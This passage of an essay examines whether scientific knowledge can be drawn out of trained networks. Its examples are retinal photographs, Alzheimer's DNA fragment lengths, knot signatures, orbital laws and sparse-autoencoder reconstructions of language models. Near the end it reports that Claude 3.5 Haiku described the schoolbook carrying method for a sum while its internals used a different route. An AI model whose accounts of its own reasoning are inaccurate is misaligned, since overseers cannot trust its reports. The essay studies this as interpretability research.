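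The results of both methods are open to interpretation. A saliency map shows where the important information is but not what it is, as the team acknowledged in a follow-up on patients with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). The maps in that study highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but the researchers couldn't tell which features the network was using.

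In the 2023 study, the researchers therefore used the pictures only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 guesses, such as that male eyes have more vessel branches, and defined a measurement for each. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs the network had never seen, then retested the nine they considered successful on another 400. In the table, a value of 1 means the male and female averages differ by one standard deviation.

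| Predicted difference | Size in the first 100 photographs | Size in the next 400 | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in males | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More vessel junctions and endpoints in males | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in males | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc in males | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter in males | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
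| More vessel coverage overall in males | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the centre in females | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel coverage in the lower outer quarter in males | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Darker area around the optic disc in males | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every difference shrank, and several disappeared. This is normal when researchers keep the largest effects from a small sample, because luck helped make some of them large. Many of the measurements also describe the same vessels, so one unrepresentative batch of photographs can make several guesses look right together. If the team had stopped after the first 100, it would have taught doctors four differences that probably don't exist or are too small to matter. (The first test actually produced ten differences below the usual 5% threshold. The team never retested the tenth, vessel coverage near the centre of the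 retina.)

The evidence for the five confirmed differences is weaker than it appears. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because the team had stated the directions beforehand. The usual two-sided tests would double the p-values, and only the differences in the branches, the junctions and the darker area would remain statistically significant. The tests also treated all 500 photographs as separate cases, although they came from 367 patients, some of whom contributed both eyes.

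### Fifteen minutes of training

Next, the team taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with retinal photographs. Participants saw one male and one female eye in each pair and chose the male. They did 100 pairs without feedback, watched a short presentation, practised on 50 pairs with the answers shown, and did 100 pairs again. The training took about 15 minutes.

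The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% and the inexperienced group from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas gave no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where novices also learned quickly once they were told what to look for.

The network's AUROC can be compared directly with these scores, because it is the network's accuracy on the same kind of task: given one male and one female eye, how often does the male eye get the higher "male" score? On photographs from the hospital that supplied the human study's measurements, the network scored 72.8%. The ophthalmologists' share of the gap closed is therefore

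(65.9 − 51.6) / (72.8 − 51.6) = 0.67

or about two thirds. On a public collection of photographs the network scored only 65.8%, and against that figure the share is 1.0. But this network was weak because it had so little training data. An earlier one, trained on nearly 1.8 million photographs, had an AUROC of 0.97. Measured against that, the ophthalmologists closed less than a third of the gap.

Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed everything the small network knew, since their scores were similar. The sizes of the confirmed differences make this doubtful. If a measurement differs by *d* standard deviations and follows a bell curve in each sex, someone who always picks the eye with the more "male" value will be right with probability

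Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For vessel junctions, *d* is 0.30 and the answer is 58%. Independent measurements combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so all five together would have a *d* of 0.55 and give 65%. But they aren't independent, because three of them count much the same vessels. Junctions and the darker area alone would give about 61%.

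So the participants did slightly better than someone could have done by measuring the five stated differences perfectly. Either the test pairs were clearer than the 400 photographs, or people picked up something else from the 50 practice pairs. In the second case, part of what they learned came from labelled examples, not the network. A group that practised on the 50 pairs without the presentation would have settled this, but the study had no control group.

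The stronger networks clearly use more information than anyone has described. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes one that clinicians built without writing code, using 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank. It was 86.5% accurate on similar photographs and 78.6% accurate on photographs from a different eye hospital. At that hospital, it was 85.4% accurate for healthy eyes but only 69.4% accurate when disease had damaged the fovea, the central pit where vision is sharpest. This suggests that the fovea contains information useful for predicting sex, but Delavari's team retested only one guess about the centre of the retina, and it failed.

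### Eleven measurements of DNA in the blood

When cells die, fragments of their DNA enter the bloodstream. Prima Mente, a company that builds AI models for biology, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA and its methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. A classifier built on Pleiades learned to detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA in a blood sample, using training data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease.

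In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and Prima Mente published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which explains what the classifier relied on. The researchers expected it to rely on methylation, because earlier work had linked methylation to Alzheimer's. Probes showed that the activations contained information about both methylation and the length of each fragment. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and traced which of its features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

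Fragment length has a plausible biological meaning. DNA in a cell is wound around protein spools, with about 147 letters around each spool, or about 167 including the stretch that links it to the next. The spools protect the DNA when a dying cell breaks it up, so unusual lengths may reflect changes in how cells pack their DNA or how they die. In Pleiades' activations, fragments of increasing length lie along a U-shaped curve, which bends differently around these biologically important lengths. Cancer researchers had already used fragment length, but nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

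Goodfire turned the finding into a formula. For each of 354 regions of the genome, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the proportion too short to go around a spool. That gave 2,478 candidate measurements for only 81 people, so many would fit the diagnoses by luck. To weed these out, they drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the measurements that their selection procedure chose in at least 90. Eleven remained. The formula is a logistic regression:

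probability of Alzheimer's = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₁*x*₁₁))

where each *x* is one of the measurements and the weights *b* come from the training data. Goodfire describes this as distillation, but the researchers seem to have fitted the formula to people's diagnoses, and not to Pleiades' predictions as true distillation would require. The model's internals told them to look at length and suggested useful cut-offs. Ordinary statistics did the rest.

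The formula had an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and the formula would have ranked about 122 of them correctly. But one unusual patient would affect 13 of those pairs, so the result is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, which would be excellent.

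A formula based on methylation alone scored 0.55 on the same people, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79. Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better, which is probably right, although the two intervals overlap a lot. A formula that combined length, methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.84, but the group was so small that the improvement from 0.78 could easily be due to chance.

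There seems to be no published score for the full Pleiades classifier on these 25 people, so we can't calculate how much of its performance the formula kept. The full model reportedly had an AUROC of 0.82 in Prima Mente's original preprint, though perhaps on different people. If it also scored 0.82 on these 25, the formula would keep (0.78 − 0.5) / (0.82 − 0.5), or 88%, of its advantage over guessing. Across the formula's interval, that share ranges from 19% to 141%.

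Goodfire wrote that validation in larger groups was under way, but no result seems to have appeared by December 2026. The later conference paper on the model, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026), presents Pleiades as a general tool for working with DNA. GEN reports in *Prima Mente Unlocks Early-Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model* that the full model is part of a live clinical study at 15 sites in the UK, where it will help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Because the model itself is being deployed, Pleiades is an example of microscope AI only in the broader sense that Sharkey and colleagues use.

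### A category, a list and a formula

The pathologists in Monza learned a visual category, mostly from examples. Such a category can include details that nobody has put into words, but its boundaries are unclear. TAF started as a group of patches that were similar according to a network's output, and Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the same as a medical concept. SARIFA requires direct contact and a minimum of five cells, which are definite criteria that people can check. Pathologists agree on SARIFA more often than on TAF, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.92 in the studies that Reitsam and colleagues reviewed, although those studies involved different readers and slides.

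The retinal differences are explicit and can be measured exactly with the right software, but the ophthalmologists had no software during the test. They had to judge by eye whether one retina had slightly more branches than another, which works poorly for a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

The Alzheimer's formula is the most exact of the three, and a computer can apply it without loss. But no one learned a skill from it. A doctor can understand that short fragments in certain regions point towards Alzheimer's, but can't see this in a patient or notice when the formula is likely to be wrong. People gained an idea about where to look for the biology of the disease, and its value depends on whether it is right.

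### Disease or artefact?

Differences in fragment length could easily be an artefact of how samples were handled. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white blood cells in the tube break down and release long pieces of DNA. If one clinic handled most of the Alzheimer's samples and another handled most of the healthy ones, a network could learn to recognise the clinic. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can show what drives a prediction, but not whether it reflects the disease or how the data was collected.

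As a precaution, the researchers' formula replaces each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions, so the ranks would hardly change if every fragment in a sample were a little longer. Ranking doesn't remove an artefact that affects some regions more than others. The resampling doesn't help either, because an artefact shared by the whole Oxford group would appear in every resample.

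Testing the formula on new people is a better check, because an accident of the first group's samples should not help predict who is ill in OPTIMA, where people differed in age, method of diagnosis and possibly how staff handled the blood. The formula scored 0.78 there, which is weak evidence against a purely local artefact. OPTIMA (Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing) is also an Oxford project, so the two groups may have more in common than the word "independent" suggests. The researchers also tried the formula on people with and without Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51. It should have scored higher if it were simply detecting illness in general.

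The evidence that TAF is not an artefact is much stronger. The Monza patients came from a different hospital in a different country, and the pathologists looked at glass slides through a microscope, so the scanner in Graz cannot explain the result. The Graz analysis had turned up a likely artefact, however. The pathologists described one of the ten main clusters as "out of focus regions" with mostly low-grade tumour, and the survival network gave those patches some of its lowest risk scores. Those scores may be due to the low-grade tumour or to the blur. Anyone who deployed the network would rely on this cluster without knowing it, but a pathologist who reads the description can leave it out.

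The retinal team's new photographs came from the same Vancouver hospital department as a third of those used to develop the network. With them, the team could show that four of the nine differences were probably flukes, but not that the other five would hold elsewhere. The hospital's data also didn't include ethnicity, which affects how dark the back of the eye looks. If the men and women had different ethnic backgrounds on average, that alone could make the area around the optic disc darker in one sex.

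When researchers test a guess on new data, it matters less whether the explanation of the network that suggested it is reliable. Saliency maps and feature visualisations can mislead, like the methods Méloux and colleagues tried on random networks. But researchers can check a guess that more vessel branches indicate a male eye by measuring new eyes, wherever the guess came from. If it is false, they have wasted some measurements and can discard it. A wider test, such as one in another country, can also rule out guesses that are true only of one hospital's data.

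Testing guesses on new data can't reveal a sign that nobody proposed, or show that a correct guess depended on the network. Another group used clinical knowledge to choose about 40 retinal measurements, compared them between men and women, and also reported differences in the vessels and around the optic disc. They didn't correct for testing so many, so about two would pass by luck, but their result suggests that people might have found these signs just by knowing that a network could tell the sexes apart. Delavari and colleagues could have checked this with a second network, which they had trained on photographs with randomly shuffled labels and which, as they confirmed, couldn't tell the sexes apart. They could have made the same visualisations from that network, written down 14 guesses from them, and counted how many passed.

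## Knots and orbits: theorems and laws drawn from trained networks

Doctors can check a sign found with a network's help only by looking at more patients. Mathematicians can try to prove a pattern found this way, and physicists can try to reduce the network to a formula. Both approaches have worked, mostly when people had a good idea of what sort of answer to expect. A disputed experiment on planetary orbits suggests that a network can predict very well without having learned the law researchers hope to find in it.

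### Predicting a knot's signature

A mathematical knot is a closed loop of string in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however you pull the string without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric. The space around most knots has a natural curved geometry, called hyperbolic, which gives it a definite volume and other measurements. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number you can calculate from a drawing of the knot. Mathematicians knew of very few connections between the geometric and algebraic invariants.

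Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a network to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen geometric measurements, using a collection of some 2.7 million knots. It was right for 78% of the knots it hadn't seen, compared with 25% for a baseline, and was never off by more than 2. This meant the signature was connected to the geometric measurements, but nobody knew how.

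To narrow it down, the team measured how sensitive the network's error *L* was to each input *x*ᵢ:

importance of input *i* = average over all knots of |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|

Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a tube around the knot. Cutting this surface open and flattening it gives a parallelogram. One side runs along the string, and its length λ is one of the inputs. The other side goes once around the string and can lean, so mathematicians write it as a complex number μ, whose real and imaginary parts are the other two inputs. A new network given only these three numbers did about as well as the first network.

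The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into one, which they called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. For a knot called 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51*i*, which gives a slope of −18.6. The knot's signature is −8, and twice that is −16, fairly close to the slope. A straight line fitted to the slope alone predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, matching the network's performance with a single number that people could understand.

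### A false conjecture and its repair

The team's first conjecture was that constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| < *c*₁ × volume + *c*₂

Several large datasets supported the conjecture, but it was false. The mathematicians suspected that certain unusual knots might violate it, so they built about 36,000 of them from braids and found counterexamples.

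*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), which contains the full proof, explains why the inequality fails. If you give *q* full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction, the slope changes by about −9*q* and the signature by about −4*q*. Twice the signature therefore changes by about −8*q*, and the left side of the inequality grows by about *q*. But the volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists you add, so no constants can make the inequality hold for every knot.

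Heavy twisting also creates very short loops in the space around the knot. The injectivity radius, which measures how narrow that space gets, becomes small. The team included it in a new inequality and proved that, for some constant *c* and every hyperbolic knot,

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The constant must be at least 0.234, and the team thinks 0.3 may be enough.

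The proof also explains the connection. It constructs a surface whose edge is the knot and uses the geometry to limit how complicated that surface is. The surface's edge twists around the knot by almost exactly the natural slope. By an older theorem of Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland, the signature is half that twist, plus a correction no larger than the surface's complexity. None of this argument came from the network. People found the proof themselves, unlike the machine-written proofs of 2026.

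### What the network contributed

DeepMind (2021) wrote that these methods had guided Marc Lackenby, one of the mathematicians, to the natural slope. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) reviewed the project step by step and was less impressed. People chose the measurements, generated the knots, invented the slope, looked for counterexamples and proved the theorem. The network showed that a relationship existed and that three inputs accounted for most of it. Davis thought conventional statistics would probably have found the same things, since there were only twelve inputs and millions of examples.

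He is probably right, although he didn't run the comparison. A simple linear regression on the original inputs could have missed the relationship, because calculating the slope involves multiplying and dividing them. Other standard methods can handle that. The team didn't look very far inside the network either. Like the saliency maps of the retina, the sensitivity measure showed only where the information was. Nobody worked out how the network combined the three numbers, and Lackenby and his colleagues didn't need to, because they recognised what the numbers described.

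Davis gave the network more credit for the project's other result, which concerns symmetric groups, the mathematics of rearranging objects. Mathematicians had conjectured for 40 years that they could calculate a certain polynomial from an unlabelled graph, but the graphs can have over 300,000 points, too many for anyone to get a feel for. A network predicted the polynomial's coefficients with accuracies between 63% and 98%. When the team examined which parts of the graphs most affected its predictions, one type of edge turned up more often than expected, although they had never given the network the edge types. The mathematicians hadn't anticipated this pattern, and it led them to a way of splitting the graph in two. They proved a formula for the polynomial based on that split. The formula didn't settle the conjecture, because they could prove only that a suitable split exists, not that every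 split of this kind works.

### Making the internals small enough to read

Symbolic regression finds a formula that fits data by trying combinations of variables, constants and operations, keeping the ones that are short and fit well, and varying them to produce new candidates. The search becomes impractical with many variables. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, therefore trained a network first and fitted formulas to its parts. If a problem has two unknown functions with a billion candidate formulas each, searching for both at once means testing 10¹⁸ combinations. Once a network has separated the functions, the program can search for each one on its own and test two billion formulas in total.

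They used a graph network, which predicts how a group of bodies will move in three steps:

1. For each pair of bodies, a small network takes in their properties and produces a list of numbers, called a message.
2. The model adds up all the messages that each body receives.
3. Another small network uses that total, and the body's own properties, to predict its acceleration.

This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the sum of the forces on a body determines its acceleration. But the messages don't have to be forces. When each message could contain 100 numbers, the true forces explained less than 4% of the variation in the messages. When the researchers allowed only two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulated space, the forces explained about 95% or more. The model adds the messages together, so messages that small have to add up the way forces do and can contain little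 else.

They also tried keeping the messages at 100 numbers and adding a penalty that pushed most of the numbers towards zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. This worked about as well for springs and gravity-like forces, but for electric charges the forces explained less than 1% of the variation.

The last step was to fit a formula to the message. The program produced candidates of increasing complexity, and the researchers chose the one where the error fell most for the complexity it added. They recovered many, but not all, of the force laws they had put into the simulations. Researchers call this method symbolic distillation.

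### A formula for dark matter

Recovering a law that the researchers programmed in only tests the method. Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to use each halo and its neighbours to predict how much denser than average the matter around it is. Their data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos.

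After training, only one number in each message seemed to carry information. The resulting formula for the excess density around halo *i* was

δᵢ = *C*₁ + *e*ᵢ / (*C*₂ + *C*₃*M*ᵢ)

*e*ᵢ = sum over neighbours *j* of (*C*₄ + *M*ⱼ) / (*C*₅ + (*C*₆*r*ᵢⱼ)^*C*₇)

where *M* is a halo's mass, *r*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the *C*s are constants. A neighbour therefore counts for more if it is heavy or close. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a simple formula designed by hand. The comparison is a little unfair because the new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three, but with so many halos, overfitting is unlikely to explain the difference.

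The researchers then repeated the process without the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings, where the density was more than twice the average. They got a formula of the same form, fitted its constants to the remaining halos, and tested both the formula and the network on the halos they had left out.

| | Average error on the halos used for training | Average error on the denser halos |
|---|---|---|
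| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on familiar halos but 37% lower on denser ones. From the familiar halos to the denser ones, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only a tenth.

So a formula can outperform its source, as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists. The network probably did worse here because it had fitted details of ordinary halos that don't apply to dense ones, and the formula was too simple to include them. This was one simulation with one cutoff, but *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) reports a similar result for a chaotic system, where formulas made better predictions than the network that produced them.

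### Newton's law from the solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA positions and velocities, recorded every half hour, and kept the next three years for testing. The network learned one adjustable number for each body during training and was not given the masses.

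The researchers built a lot of physics into the network. It calculated each body's acceleration by dividing the sum of its messages by the adjustable number. This is Newton's second law, so the number acts as a mass. The messages between two bodies were always equal and opposite, as in Newton's third law. Training also included random rotations to teach the network that no direction in space is special.

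The program tested over a hundred million formulas against the trained network's messages. The best one said that the force between two bodies has size

*F* = *GM*₁*M*₂ / *r*²

which is Newton's law of gravitation. The network's own predicted orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months, and the formula's stayed accurate for longer. Lemos and colleagues then put the formula in place of the part of the network that computed the messages, and learned the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. With these masses, the formula predicted the three test years about as well as Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

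The formula should also work far outside the solar system, where the network would be useless. But the result is weaker evidence for automatic discovery than it may sound. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that it depended on Newton's other laws and on symmetry, so the method only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance. NASA's positions also come from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they are much cleaner than the data Kepler or Newton had.

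### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a model with none of this physics built in. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. It did this almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

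To find out whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers tested how well it could learn to predict forces. If it already represented masses and distances in the right way, it should need only a few examples. They fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on the correct force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

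*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

which depends on the planet's mass and not on its distance from the star. As a check, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and from its predictions they recovered Newton's law every time. The task was therefore possible for a learner that had the right information in the right form.

The strange formulas are evidence that the model's predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but not that the model was computing cosines, because symbolic regression returns its best candidate even when nothing fits well. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relied on many separate shortcuts that worked for particular parts of the data.

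They found a clearer example of a shortcut in the board game Othello. They trained models to predict legal moves, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The model seemed to have learned enough about the board to list the legal moves, which was all its training required.

This is a serious problem for microscope AI, which can reveal only what a model has learned. The counting argument about chess tables showed that most conceivable rules have no short statement. The law of gravity does have one, but if the model predicted orbits without it, even researchers who understood the model completely would find only a collection of shortcuts, each correct within its range. People might learn to predict orbits from these shortcuts, but they wouldn't learn why planets move as they do or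 be able to apply the knowledge to anything else.

The test was also harsh in that its simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, which made every orbit a perfect ellipse. A model could predict such an orbit by continuing the curve, without representing any forces. Vafa and colleagues again got a wrong law when they tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, but two bodies alone also move in ellipses. By contrast, Lemos and colleagues used data in which planets and moons pull on each other, and their network had to predict accelerations directly.

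### Was the law there after all?

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the model's weights, and trained a linear probe to predict the force from its activations. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuned model had lost some of its information about speed and distance, and Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

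That explanation fits the test on our own solar system. It fits the five wrong laws less well, since those came from fine-tuning on systems whose stars had different masses. The probe's readings were also off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them contained a 1/*r*² term but also an extra term that isn't in Newton's law. Because force depends on distance, any model that represents distance will have activations related to force, whether or not it uses forces to make its predictions.

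Still, the reply matters for microscope AI, because probing a model without changing it is much closer to the proposed method than fine-tuning is. The reply also undermines the confident conclusion in *From Observation to Insight* that the model never learned the physics and so no tool, however good, could find it there.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, agree that the original model failed to learn Newton's law, and they investigate why. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Even after training, its map of space was distorted. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

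They then varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100, probes found the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998), but found the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, this was reversed, and probes found the force with an *R*² of about 0.999. The reason is that over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*²

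To predict the next position, a model given only the last two has to compute the acceleration from the force. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

The model with the longer history had learned something like Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses, which would have been an important discovery if nobody had known it. This model also predicted better, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Developers who chose the most accurate model would therefore have ended up with Kepler's law and not Newton's. Restricting the model made it learn Newton's deeper law but reduced its accuracy, although in Cranmer and colleagues' simulations the penalty on messages usually improved predictions. So a model can have readable internals without losing accuracy, but developers can't rely on this.

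Both replies also relied on knowing the answer in advance. Probing for force is an obvious choice only to someone who already knows Newton's laws. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding an unknown law would also require a way to search the activations for simple relationships.

### Larger scientific models

Evidence from models trained on real scientific data is mixed. *From Observation to Insight* reports that sparse autoencoders found features in protein models that match known binding sites and structural patterns. In models of single cells, the internals seem to reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. These models also did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. The paper argues that researchers can't count on extracting explanations after training, and should design models that learn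 reusable mechanisms from the start. Cranmer's narrow messages are a small example of this, but they worked because he already knew the problem involved pairs of bodies.

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) looked at general-purpose models that make predictions from tables of numbers. The models filled in missing values of physical quantities well, although nobody had trained them on physical laws. But they showed no sign of using the rule that the units in a law must balance, so that a formula for a distance can't give an answer in kilograms. Physics students learn to use this rule to rule out wrong formulas before looking at any data.

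Some particle physicists are more hopeful. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) suggests training large models on experimental and simulated data and then studying the models, on the grounds that they must contain some sort of theory of the data. The physicists hope this might reveal new physics that ordinary analysis has missed, but they also mention the less exciting use of describing the detectors' quirks in more detail. A model trained to predict a detector's readings has to learn those quirks as well as the physics, and nobody has a correct theory of the unknown physics to test it against.

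## Language models: how much survives when internals are put into words

Researchers studying retinas, knots or orbits could each use a network to answer one question. A language model has learned grammar, chemistry, law, cooking and thousands of other subjects, and nobody has a list of what it knows. Without such a list, researchers usually estimate how much of this knowledge they can put into words by replacing part of the model with their own reconstruction of it and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting text.

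### Swapping in the reconstruction

The simplest version uses a sparse autoencoder, the second network that rewrites activations as a few active features. Researchers run the model up to one layer, replace the activations there with the ones rebuilt from the features, and let the remaining layers finish. They then measure the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. *SharedSAE* (2026), which fits one set of features to several language models, scores the swap as

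share recovered = (loss with average activations − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with average activations − normal loss)

A score of 1 means the swap made no difference, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction worked no better than feeding the layer the same average activations for every text.

Scores like this can make a reconstruction look much better than it is, because they compare it with a model that has a whole layer knocked out, and almost anything improves on that. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0 and rises to 12 when researchers set a layer to zero. A reconstruction with a loss of 2.24 recovers 9.76 of those 10 points, or about 98%. But under the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, where loss is proportional to compute⁻⁰·⁰⁵, training the model with a tenth of the compute would also raise its loss by about 12%, to 2.24.

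OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) raised this problem about its own results, which include the GPT-4 swap that Sharkey and colleagues cite. Compared with setting the layer to zero, using the features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, but the altered model predicted text no better than a model trained with a tenth of the compute. That doesn't mean the features held only a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge, because models learn common patterns early and need far more training to learn rare ones. A model trained with a tenth of the compute still has nearly all the grammar but knows fewer obscure facts. Those facts matter more for microscope AI, since people already know the grammar.

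Replacing one layer is also easier than replacing many. To replace more of the computation, researchers use transcoders, which are trained to imitate what a layer does to its input. They can replace all the layers that process each word separately and keep the original attention layers, which move information between words. According to Barez and colleagues, the resulting model has the same top prediction for the next word as the original on only about half of prompts.

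Errors build up from layer to layer. If each of 30 layers kept 98% of what mattered, and later layers didn't make up for the losses, all 30 together would keep 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares three ways to test replacements for a model's layers. Researchers can replace a single layer, replace every layer but give each one the original model's activations, or replace every layer and give each one the output of the replacements before it, including their errors. A perfect reconstruction would do about equally well on all three, but only the last tests whether the replacement can run without the original model.

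Some recent figures look much better, but they are limited evidence that a model's behaviour survives. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports transcoders for two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, that explain 70–80% of the variance and have a "replacement score" of about 0.8. That score measures the share of the influence on an answer that passes through the features rather than through leftover error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore counts it as a measure of reconstruction, which doesn't show whether the altered model behaves like the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measures behaviour and reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. But it used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, so the figure is weak evidence about the model's other abilities.

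### From features to sentences

Nobody can read a list of active features until someone has described what each one stands for. Knowledge therefore gets lost twice, first between the activations and the features, and again between the features and their descriptions. Suppose the features keep 80% of what a model uses, and the descriptions let a reader recover 60% of what the features hold. The reader then has access to

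0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

or just under half. Perfect features would raise this only to 60%, while perfect descriptions would raise it to 80%. If people then learn half of what they read, they end up with 24%. The calculation assumes that each step loses a typical sample of the model's knowledge. If both steps lose mostly the rare and specialised parts, people could miss nearly everything they hoped to learn while the average still looked respectable.

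In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, then tested each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict when the neuron would respond. Of about 307,000 neurons, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a high score can't show whether a description captures what a neuron does or something that usually happens at the same time.

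Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested both steps together in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025). They replaced one layer with a transcoder and had a language model describe its features in English. They then had a model predict how active each feature should be, using only the descriptions and the surrounding text. The loss rose about as much as if they had replaced the layer's output with zeros.

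That result is less surprising than it sounds, because nearly every feature should be inactive at any moment. With 30,000 features, a reader who wrongly predicts that 1% of them are active adds 300 false activations to perhaps 50 real ones. The test is also stricter than microscope AI requires, because a person learning chemistry from a model's features wouldn't have to predict the strength of each one. The result still suggests that the descriptions are a much bigger problem than the features.

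### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Asking the model how it does something would be far easier. Surgeons leave out many of their steps when asked, but a language model might do better because it has read a great many explanations.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its internals in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it instead described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the one and adding the tens.

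Claude's explanation describes a valid way to add, but the model used a different one. This is probably because Claude learned to explain sums from people's explanations and learned to do them by predicting answers, and nothing in its training required the two to match. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also gave plausible reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. If the model had found an addition method unknown to mathematicians, anyone who asked how it adds would still have got the schoolbook method.

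The same team could check its explanations by changing features inside the model. When Claude named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated a feature for Texas. The researchers replaced that feature with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best standard available, because a wrong explanation would have predicted a change that didn't happen. But analyzing each prompt takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for faster methods.

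### Models that translate activations

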